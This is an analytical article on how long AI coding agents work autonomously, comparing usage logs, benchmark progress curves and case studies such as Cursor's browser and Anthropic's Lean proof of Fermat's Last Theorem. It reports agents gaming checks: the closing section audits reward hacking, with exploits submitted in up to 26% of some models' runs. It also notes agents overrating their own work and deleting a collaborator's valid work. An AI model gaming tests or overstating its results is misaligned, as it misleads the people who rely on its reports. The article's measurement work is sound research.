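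The 71 hours are summed agent time. They could come from three agents running around the clock, or nine running through an eight-hour working day. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents active at once at some point, and 10.7% never ran two at once. Outside the company, around two-thirds of users never ran two at once. The total therefore shows how much work one person can keep going, and a user could reach it without any single turn lasting longer than an hour.

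The total also depends on what counts as active time. Johnston and colleagues include gaps of up to 30 minutes between the agent's responses and remove longer ones, which they say often come from an agent waiting for its user. If an agent asks a question mid-turn at noon and the user approves the next step at 12:25, the 25 minutes count as running time, but if the user replies at 12:35, all 35 minutes are removed. A silent 45-minute build would also be removed, even if the agent had good reason to start it. Some cut-off is necessary, and 30 minutes is reasonable for measuring daily use, but ten 20-minute waits could add more than three hours to someone's total.

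The three datasets use different clocks for different groups of people:

| | What the clock measures | Whose work | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One turn, from start to stop | Interactive Claude Code users | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, at its peak |
| Jellyfish Research | One turn in whole minutes, with idle gaps | Claude Code users at companies | 1 minute | 94 minutes at the 99.9th percentile |
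| Johnston and colleagues | All of one person's turns in a day, without gaps over 30 minutes | OpenAI employees | 2.5 hours | About 71 hours at the 99th percentile |

Competent analyses of real logs can give either 45 seconds or 71 hours as the time a coding agent works "on its own".

Johnston and colleagues also found that, in a sample of individual accounts, the first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a skilled person over an hour. Users seem to assign the broad job first and then send narrower refinements. These later messages therefore probably contribute to many finished programs, and reporting only the longest turn would leave them out.

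### Agent-workdays and unassisted success at OpenAI

OpenAI has also reported twice on its own research staff. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. At eight hours per workday, that is 24.8 hours of agent time per person per day, or about one agent running continuously for each person. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

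By October, the figure had grown to 5.7 workdays (45.6 hours) of agent running time per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the agent running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

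OpenAI's data on interventions are more useful for judging autonomy. For the September report, the company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each delegated task would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If most of those failed, the agents' real success rate would be lower than the published one.

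A success rate can change a lot depending on whether it counts tasks where a person helped. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and 30 succeed, 16 of them after someone stepped in. A company could report a 30% success rate or a 14% unassisted one, and most readers would assume that "autonomous" referred to the unassisted rate.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed with figures for unassisted work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

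| Time a person would need | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours in this table are human working time, so the table shows that agents completed larger pieces of work without help, but not how long the agents ran.

Agents completed some of the remaining tasks with help, so not all of them were failures. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so it isn't safe to combine the November percentages with the September finding on interventions.

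The improvement is large, but some of it may come from people choosing tasks better. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could have a considerable effect because success varied widely with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% when writing code to run and serve models. If those were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from a quarter of all tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% with no change in the agents.

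Watching a training run can also take days, mostly spent waiting, so the kind of work with the 79% success rate could produce some very long runs.

### Why logs can understate or overstate ability

Usage logs can understate what agents are able to do, because many people ask for little. Johnston and colleagues estimate that only 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request in December 2025 that would take a skilled person eight hours. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%.

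Habits also differ between groups that use the same tools. In Anthropic's data, one turn in a thousand lasted about 45 minutes or more. In TraceLab, whose users mostly do research on computer systems, about one request in a hundred lasted that long. The dates and the mix of agents differ too, but the difference in users probably explains much of the gap.

Growth in users can make the longest turns appear to shrink. Suppose a product's users double overnight, and the new users produce as many turns as the existing users but no long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns is then the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though nobody has changed how they work. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests this as one reason the 99.9th percentile fell after its January peak. The other reason it suggests is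 that people returned from their holidays and switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

The longest unattended runs may also be missing from the data. Johnston and colleagues exclude turns that run as part of a batch script, and Anthropic's turn times cover only interactive sessions. Starting an agent from a script before going home is a natural way to run one for 30 hours, but that run would appear in neither dataset. Even where the logs include restart loops like Carlini's, a two-week project looks like thousands of separate short sessions. Better models also shorten turns by doing the same work faster.

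Other features of the data make agents look more autonomous than they are. A turn can include a three-hour wait for a build, or forty human approvals. A daily total can combine the work of nine agents. People can also correct the work outside the agent by editing a file in another window, and the agent's log may then record only that the file changed. The longest reported times come from the heaviest users, who tend to prepare their projects well and know which jobs an agent can finish.

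For a typical user, the logs probably understate what a current agent could do alone, since most people stop it or give it something new to do long before it reaches a limit. The logs probably overstate this for record-length runs, because a run that includes a lot of waiting is more likely to set a record.

### Cues that nobody notices

Gorman, the software trainer who doubts that reliable long runs exist, finds the Clever Hans effect hard to rule out even when people report that they never intervened. Simply counting interventions wouldn't solve this problem. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to tiny movements its questioners made unknowingly. When the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse usually got it wrong.

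A programmer can do something similar with an agent, since people tend to ask "Are you sure the login works?" when the login is broken. Somebody who types "continue" after good plans and "hmm, any other ideas?" after bad ones is steering the project, but may sincerely remember leaving the agent alone. Gorman doesn't give an example of a run that such cues rescued, so it's unclear how often this happens. It seems most likely in sessions with many short messages, and much less likely when the user is asleep, as Silas Alberti was during the overnight run at Cognition.

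If a usage log shows no human input after the first message and no outside changes to the files, nobody cued the agent during the run. If people did send more messages, a reviewer can read them and test whether they mattered by running the same agent several times from the same starting files, with each of those messages replaced by "Continue". If the results are about as good, the original messages probably contributed little. Pfungst ran a similar test on the horse Clever Hans, using questioners who didn't know the answer. The test takes several runs because an agent can do well or badly by chance, and repeating a 30-hour run ten times is expensive.

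The usage data published so far are poorly suited to such a test. TraceLab's logs leave out the conversation text, so outsiders can count the messages but can't check them for hints. Anthropic's researchers can't read their users' sessions either, for privacy reasons, and rely on Claude's classifications. A company that announces a record run on its own project doesn't have this privacy constraint and could publish every message.

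Developers can also give the model hints before a run starts. A developer who has watched three attempts fail will write the fourth specification to avoid the same problems. The log of the fourth run might contain no human input, and the help would show up only in the logs of the failed attempts.

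## Whether the later hours add anything

A progress curve shows whether the later hours of a run improved the result. To draw one, an evaluator saves a copy of the project at regular intervals, scores each copy on hidden tests, and plots the scores against elapsed time and again against tokens used. If the score and the token count both stay flat for three hours, the agent was probably waiting. If the score stays flat while the token count keeps rising, the agent was working, but without any benefit that the tests could measure.

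ByteDance's *EdgeBench* measures progress this way. Its software scores the work at fixed intervals and hides those scores from the agent, which could otherwise use them as extra feedback. The agent can also submit work and get feedback on it. After a run ends, evaluators can still take earlier copies of the work from the project's version history, provided the agent saved often enough.

### Four runs with the same ending

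The figures in this table are invented. Four agents each work for 30 hours on a program with 200 hidden tests, and the table gives the number of tests that each saved copy passes:

| | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 40 | 75 | 105 | 135 | 160 |
| Plateau | 110 | 150 | 158 | 160 | 160 |
| Repetition | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Regression | 95 | 150 | 185 | 170 | 160 |

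A company could describe any of these as a 30-hour run that passed 80% of the tests. In the steady run, the agent passed 25 more tests in the last six hours. In the plateau run, it kept trying new ideas after hour 12, but few of them worked. In the repetition run, it kept making the same tool calls. Only the log can show this, because an unsuccessful search for improvements also produces a flat line. In the regression run, the agent broke 25 working tests after hour 18, so its user would have been better off with the version from then.

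Researchers often plot the best score so far instead of the current one. That line can never fall, so for the regression run it would stay at 185 to the end. This is fair if somebody can identify the best saved copy afterwards, but a developer without hidden tests may not be able to.

A score can also stop rising because it is already close to the highest the test allows. Zhang and colleagues found that four research scaffolds had reached almost identical results on a circle-packing puzzle after 5 million tokens each. Even another billion tokens could have improved the score very little.

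### SWE-Marathon's 1,300 runs

SWE-Marathon, the benchmark by Desai and colleagues, has 20 tasks. In eight, the agent reproduces existing software, for instance by rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in the programming language Rust. In five, it copies a commercial or public product. Another five involve machine learning, and two are optimisation problems. One of the products is a chat application like Slack that runs across several servers. The agent's version has to pass 143 automatic tests, and another agent then operates the interface to judge its usability. Testing Anthropic's 30-hour chat application this way would be a much better check than counting its lines.

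The researchers tested 13 model-scaffold pairs. Six used a scaffold from the model's own maker, and seven used the open-source Terminus 2. Each pair attempted every task five times, with time limits of two to ten hours that weren't disclosed to the agents. No pair succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The newest Claude and GPT models tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so current agents may well do better.

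A run counts as a success only if it meets all of a task's requirements, so an agent that had 95% of the features working after nine hours gets the same result as one that produced nothing. The success rates therefore don't show how much each hour added, but the logs do record what the agents were doing.

Many agents repeated earlier tool calls. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls had the same function and arguments as an earlier call in the run, compared with 4% in Claude Code, the scaffold with the least duplication. One agent in Terminus 2 made the same call 877 times in a row. Some repetition is legitimate, because an agent should rerun tests after changing the code. When Desai and colleagues counted only clear waste, such as rereading a file or making an edit that changed nothing, it made up 6–18% of tool calls, depending on the scaffold.

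Long streaks of identical calls were associated with failure in three of the five main scaffolds. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% for runs with the shortest streaks to 3.2% for those with the longest, and in the scaffolds for Kimi and Gemini it fell from a little over 10% to zero. A stuck agent tends to repeat itself, so the streaks may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. They would still be a useful warning sign during a long run, since a simple script can detect them without analyzing the code.

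Desai and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 sort 526 failures, from about half of the tasks, by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The code didn't work | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 4.0% |

About four times as many agents ran out of time as gave up too soon. But all except two of the 526 runs also showed some weakness in how the agent tested its work, so more time alone might not have been enough. Of 83 timeouts examined more closely, 63 (76%) came from Terminus 2, which accounted for 54% of all runs in the benchmark. Its duplicated calls could be one reason, but it also ran several of the weaker models, which might have been slow in any scaffold.

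The result looks worst for compaction, since none of the 71 Terminus 2 runs that used its summariser succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those that didn't. If the true rate were 8.9% for both groups, 71 failures in a row would happen about once in 750 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But context windows fill up more often on hard tasks and in runs that are going badly. Three of the seven models also had windows of about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the other four had a million. The models with smaller windows would need summaries much sooner, and they may have failed for other reasons.

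*EdgeBench* has a fairer test of compaction because it changed only the size of the window. Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks, with compaction at either 200,000 or one million tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Earlier compaction therefore probably lowers scores somewhat, but the agent with the smaller window kept improving throughout, and the gap didn't widen as summaries accumulated.

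### Why failed runs tend to be long

Runs that used more tokens also did slightly worse in SWE-Marathon. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each task by token use and combined the ranks across tasks. The fifth of runs with the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth with the most. If the ranking included all 1,300 runs, each fifth had 260, which means about 29 successes compared with 22. Chance could easily produce a difference that large.

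Even a larger gap wouldn't show that extra work does harm. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, which would produce such a gap if easy and hard tasks were ranked together. Ranking within each task removes that problem, but a gap can still appear because agents usually stop when they think they have succeeded and keep going when they know they haven't.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task in each hour, stops as soon as it does, and never makes anything worse. It succeeds in 41% of runs with a five-hour limit and 65% with a ten-hour limit (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the later hours help. But under the ten-hour limit, successful runs last 4.6 hours on average and every failed run lasts ten, so someone who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that long runs are bad for the agent.

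SWE-Marathon's ranking also combines all 13 pairs, which is a problem because Opus 4.7 typically used over 50 times as many tokens in Claude Code as GPT-5.5 did in Terminus 2. The top and bottom fifths therefore contain different mixtures of agents. The relation between token use and success also varies between tasks. When agents had to move a robot-control program from one machine-learning library to another, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed ones 9.0 million. On a task about aligning biological networks, the medians were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.5 million.

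Shorter tasks show a much steeper decline. Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, grouped runs by the number of actions that the agent took, out of a nominal 100. These are the results for the small model DeepSeek-v4-flash in ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning and actions:

| Benchmark | 1–20 actions | 61–100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information in documents) | 97.2% succeeded | 14.1% succeeded |
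| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | 84.8% succeeded | 34.7% succeeded |

The groups differ in their tasks as well as in behaviour, so difficulty could explain much of the fall. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures don't show what would happen under a different limit. The 34.7% success rate after more than 60 actions could even be an argument for allowing longer runs, since a limit of 60 would have cut off those successes.

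Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried to separate the two influences for scientific research. Nine agents each carried out 15 research projects and wrote them up as papers, with no time limit. An agent that ended its session could restart up to five times to improve its work. The researchers compared pairs of runs using Somers' D, which is the share of pairs in which the longer run did better minus the share in which it did worse. It ranges from −1 to 1.

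When Lee and colleagues compared different agents on the same project, D was about −0.3, which means that the longer run did worse in roughly two pairs out of three. This mostly reflects differences between the agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of 19.5 hours and met about half of the scientists' requirements, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.9 hours and met about three-quarters. When the researchers compared one agent's runs on different projects, D was close to zero, but differences in the projects' difficulty could hide a real benefit from longer runs. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that longer runs produced better papers, so a 19-hour run shouldn't count in an agent's favor. But neither comparison tested the same agent on the same project with more and less time, so the results don't show whether a user should stop that agent after ten hours.

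### The same run, later on

A progress curve avoids much of this trouble by comparing each run with its own earlier state. The table gives average best scores so far, out of 100, for the 134 tasks in *EdgeBench*:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
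| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The later hours add a little. Each model had 70–76% of its final score after two hours, and the last four hours added between 1.1 and 2.5 points. GPT-5.4 took all twelve hours to slightly exceed Opus 4.8's two-hour score.

The S-shaped curve that the ByteDance researchers fitted to these averages has this formula, where *S* is the score and *t* is the time:

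*S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)*

*S_max* is the highest score the curve approaches, *t_mid* is the time the agent takes to reach half of *S_max*, and *β* sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose, for illustration, that *t_mid* is two hours and *β* is 1. The agent reaches 50% of *S_max* after two hours, 86% after twelve and 94% after thirty, so the last 18 hours of a 30-hour run add about eight percentage points. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to runs of up to 72 hours, but only for two models on 18 tasks. They also predicted the twelve-hour averages quite accurately from the first six and a half hours.

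Single runs are far less regular, with long plateaus, sudden jumps and some regressions. In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, but only 27 of them raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, when the agent used the feedback to find the weakest part of its analysis and focused on that. Most changes in the final hours failed, but a few nearly doubled the score for one component, which added about seven points to the total.

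Other agents reach a point where more time stops helping. *AREX-2* (2026) calls this the effective horizon and measures it by giving agents five hours on each of 188 open-ended computer science problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash after three, while the paper's own agent was still making small gains at the end. In *EdgeBench*, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained another 7.7 points after its second hour. The effective horizon therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a company that reports one should say which tasks it used.

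An experiment that sets the budget in advance can also show whether a larger budget makes results worse, which a best-so-far curve can't. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested five systems on continuing coding tasks after something in the project had changed, with budgets from 500,000 to 16 million tokens. Each doubling up to 4 million added between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points to the success rate. Going from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, and the final rates were only 7–12%. More tokens didn't fix the agents' main failures, which included relying on outdated information and deleting a collaborator's valid work.

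### Bigger budgets on FrontierSWE

FrontierSWE has some of the longest tasks of any coding benchmark. In the first version, from April 2026, agents ran for an average of 11 hours per task and failed nearly all of them, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the second version, from September, which has a 20-hour limit and 34 tasks, including a new version of Git in the language Zig and a weather-forecasting model. Each model attempts every task five times for a score between 0 and 100%. The leaderboard gives the average time per task and the best and worst of the five scores, which helps show how much luck matters. These figures all describe finished runs, so they don't show how much the later hours added to a score.

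MirrorCode, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in April 2026, also closely resembles SWE-Marathon and has agents write 24 programs from scratch. According to its title, it offers evidence that AI can do some "weeks-long coding tasks". Those weeks are human working time, so we can't infer from them how long the agents ran or when their progress stopped.

For progress over time, the best FrontierSWE figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who recorded scores at 175 million tokens and again at 700 million on four tasks from the first version. With one worker, reaching the two budgets took an average of 18 and 62 hours. With three, it took 7.4 and 22.6 hours:

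| Task | Best existing scaffold | New scaffold, three workers | New scaffold, one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An XML-reading library in assembly language | 19.7 → 24.6 | 18.8 → 31.3 | 21.6 → 27.1 |
| Git in Zig | 24.3 → 28.0 | 20.4 → 28.8 | 21.8 → 25.7 |
| Dart in Haskell | 26.7 → 38.6 | 15.4 → 45.3 | 12.1 → 14.8 |
| A compiler for the language Lua | 83.0 → 90.7 | 80.2 → 96.2 | 93.4 → 97.3 |

The new scaffold with three workers was behind at a quarter of the budget but finished ahead on every task, so anyone who had stopped the test at 175 million tokens would have picked the wrong scaffold. The last column is the closest to a long run by a single agent. There, one worker at a time gained about four points per task between roughly hour 18 and hour 62, a real but modest gain for nearly two more days of work.

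Each entry comes from one run, so some of these gains could be luck. The 30-point jump on the Dart task is especially suspect. The final score was 14.8 with one worker, 45 with three, 18.1 with seven, and 38.1 with 15, and the number of workers seems unlikely to have such an erratic effect. Zhang and colleagues repeated a smaller test on the XML library. Starting three times from the same saved state, they let the scaffold use another 100 million tokens, and the average score rose from 16.1 to 18.8. From a later saved state, it rose from 17.7 to 20.1. These gains were well beyond the variation between the three repeats, so the extra work clearly helped on this task.

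### One long run or several short ones

A rising curve could still be the result of many lucky tries, since an agent that simply started again every two hours would also get a better best score over time. *EdgeBench* tested this on 17 tasks by giving Opus 4.8 either one continuous twelve-hour run or six separate two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The long run averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the progress, and the agent must have gained something from its earlier work. The test didn't cover restart loops like Carlini's, which keep the project's files.

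According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with independent attempts. The sessions improved faster than the independent attempts at first but fell behind as they grew longer, so several shorter sessions could do better on the same budget.

*SEAR* (2026) suggests one way to reconcile these results. Its agents wrote programs for robots, either in one long session or in three sessions a third as long, with only the best of the three counting. The long session did better when agents typically needed more time than a short session allowed to succeed even once. On two-hour tasks, some models hadn't succeeded after 40 minutes, and splitting the time lowered their scores by 5 to 24 points. The same reasoning probably applies to large coding projects. If an agent needs ten hours to get a compiler working at all, 15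 two-hour attempts from scratch will produce nothing, while one 30-hour run leaves 20 hours for repairs. If it needs only 40 minutes, the short attempts may work better.

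## Whether the finished software works

Most long runs end when the agent reports that it has finished. That report may be wrong even after 30 hours of steady progress on tests, because weak tests can pass when the program doesn't start.

### Seven checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | A claim that somebody can test | The agent may be mistaken |
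| Tests the agent wrote | Evidence that the program does what the agent intended | The tests may repeat the agent's misunderstandings |
| Visible tests | Somebody else's definition of success | The agent may fit the program to those tests |
| Hidden tests | Cases the agent couldn't prepare for | The tests may miss important features |
| Comparison with a reference program | Correct answers for any number of inputs | The reference may have faults, or may not exist |
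| Review by maintainers | A judgement on whether people can use and change the code | Nobody can read a million lines carefully |
| Formal proof | Certainty that a stated property holds in every case | The statement may leave out something important |

Agents tend to overrate their work. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so by about 20 points. The tests that agents write are of limited help because they can contain the same mistakes as the code. An agent that wrongly assumes every month has 30 days will build that error into both its calendar and the test for it.

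Hidden tests avoid this problem, but they are hard to use alone on long jobs. Engineers normally get feedback as they work, and an agent without any would need extremely detailed instructions. Desai and colleagues therefore gave agents visible checks for most SWE-Marathon tasks and kept stricter hidden ones for the final score. To validate the tests, they required that a human-written solution pass and that an agent that did nothing fail. One task compares the agent's Java tool with an established one in 68,186 tests. Desai and colleagues also cite the SpecBench benchmark, where the gap between visible and hidden test results widens as programs get larger. If that holds generally, visible tests are least reliable for the large projects that long runs produce.

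Maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, are hard to place in the ranking. They may miss a bug that an automatic test would catch, but they also reject working code that nobody could safely change later.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor tested a scaffold that runs many agents at once by having them build a web browser. Lin, the engineer in charge, described the goal as building the browser from scratch, and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had worked on it for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin linked to the code but didn't explain how to run it or say whether the browser worked. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes a bolder post by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who wrote that the browser "kind of works"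 after a week without human intervention.

Two days after Lin's post, a programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), challenged it in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The programmer had tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. The project's automatic checks were also failing. The programmer then checked the last 100 commits, found none that compiled cleanly, and suspected that the agents had never run the compiler.

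That suspicion is probably wrong. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes hundreds of agents compiling at the same time and overloading the machine's disk. Lin had also decided to tolerate broken commits, because when the scaffold required every commit to be perfect, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Allowing a small, steady number of errors kept the agents working, but Lin concedes that such a project needs a clean version, which an agent repairs regularly before release. Cursor published the January code without a clean version of this kind.

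The critic's search shows that anyone who downloaded the code that day got a program that didn't run. It doesn't show that the browser had never compiled, because the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and at that rate the 100 commits searched cover six minutes of a week-long run.

Lin, posting on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the scaffold sometimes left the code incomplete. By then, Lin had added a newer version that compiled. On 19 January, Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison was very impressed. In an interview with Lin four days later, Willison described Wikipedia and CNN as usable but a little slow (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). One of the agents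 had disabled JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the part of the browser that runs it was unfinished.

It isn't clear who made the repairs. In a second thread with wilsonzlin, one participant found a repair that Cursor's agent had at least helped with. The critic pointed to two commits under a username that is the default when a person logs in to a rented cloud machine, compared with more than 3,700 under the usual one. That is weak evidence that a person made the repairs, but the question matters because the repaired version is the one outsiders were able to run.

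People also argued over the claim that the browser was built "from scratch." According to a commenter in the first thread, it used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, to split up HTML and match style rules, and a library called Taffy for two kinds of page layout. The agents had written the other layout methods and the page's internal structure themselves. They had also temporarily added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, while other agents worked on a new one. The new engine was itself based on a parser that Lin had written earlier as a personal project.

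Lin accepted part of the criticism and began removing some of the libraries, but denied that the agents had merely connected existing pieces. The instructions had never specified which libraries the agents could use. A self-described browser expert in the second thread agreed that the agents had done more than connect libraries, but thought the result was worse than if they had, calling it a "uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine. Both the expert and Willison could be right, since a program can display several pages correctly even if its design can't support a full engine. Lin also writes that the architecture of an earlier, simpler version couldn't be extended into a full browser.

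Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a rival browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days. Its 20,000 lines of code display web pages without any outside Rust libraries. The two browsers have different features, and a person steered the smaller one throughout, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better. It does suggest that the larger browser's million lines are a poor measure of what it can do.

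Cursor says the system ran unattended for the week. Lin told Willison that once people had given it an instruction, they could stop it but not steer it. People revised the instructions between runs. Neither of Lin's posts gives a score on the public test suites for browsers. Such a score would have answered much of the criticism.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is certainly correct, but people did step in during the run. The theorem says no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, from September 2026, describes how Claude agents rewrote a version of Wiles's proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The run took eleven days in August and came before the 30-hour formalisation that Anthropic announced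 in November for newer models.

The core of Lean is a small program called the kernel. It accepts a step only if the step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and from what it has already accepted, so it rejects an invalid proof no matter how an agent arrived at it. False statements did circulate during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, describes a lemma that one agent had approved and another then refuted with a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove something false, but the error couldn't have entered the finished proof.

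Even after a proof checker accepts a result, the final statement might not mean what people think, the proof might depend on an extra assumption, or the checker might have a bug.

At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, the online platform that coordinated the agents marked the theorem as proved. The platform had checked each of about 30,000 theorems separately, taking the theorems it depended on as given. In a message to the team that evening, one agent recommended calling the theorem proved on the platform, "pending the independent re-check", rather than formalised. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems that the final proof uses, and the day after that they built them as one project. That build would have failed if the proof had used any placeholder or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version. Then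 nanoda, a second kernel written independently by other programmers, accepted everything.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, also checked it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. He used an agent to pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and read the roughly 100 lines it found. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

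The worry about the checker was reasonable. A few days later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug that could make Lean display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but bugs like this are a good reason to use two checkers. Anthropic's files had used affected versions, but the bug gives no reason to doubt this proof, because the files contain millions of lines of the expected mathematics and also passed the second kernel.

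None of this shows how much people intervened in the run. Anthropic says Claude worked "largely autonomously". People wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, but they commented on priorities and offered encouragement. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, told the agents at one point that a particular construction "sounds high priority". Each such message is an intervention and may have saved the agents days of work on a less useful branch. Anthropic doesn't publish the total amount of human input. The Next Web reports that it came to two sentences, but Anthropic gives those two as examples.

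The eleven-day figure also excludes some of the work. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project, and material from those attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The agents also adapted 106 files from two human-led projects.

Dozens of agents worked over the eleven days and wrote about six billion output tokens. At 70 tokens a second, that would take 90 agents writing nonstop, so either the agents wrote almost constantly or Anthropic's internal model is faster than 70 tokens a second.

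The proof is certainly correct, but it would be hard to maintain and would do badly at the maintainers' review. About two weeks after the run, Claude compared it with the entry rules of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and concluded that it would fail most of them. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. After an upgrade to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the files needed individual repairs.

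Most software can't get this kind of certainty, because nobody has a short, complete statement of what it should do. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so people can agree on exactly what Claude had to prove. A formal proof about a browser or a chat application would cover only the properties that somebody had written down.

### How often agents game the checks

Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs for reward hacking. An AI judge read each run's log and test results and gave the run a suspicion score. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards passing without doing the work. In 10.2% (132 runs), the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks, and none of these runs earned credit.

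The true number could be above zero, because a trick that fooled the tests and left no trace in the log would count as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. They had also worked unusually hard to prevent such tricks, including by using an agent to look for loopholes in each task before they accepted it. They cite a study that found loopholes in more than 15% of tasks across five other benchmarks. A developer who leaves an agent running over the weekend probably has weaker protection than any of these benchmarks.

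The rates vary widely by model. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 0.5%. An agent that doesn't submit exploits can still produce broken work. In the sample of failures that the researchers sorted by cause, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had none from reward hacking, but it had the largest share from checking its own work poorly, at 20%.

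GPT-5.5 labeled nearly all the failures in that sample (99.6%) as showing weak self-checking. It assigned the labels after each run had failed, and almost any failure looks like one that a better test could have caught. Desai and colleagues don't give the same figure for successful runs, which is needed to tell whether weak checking causes failure.

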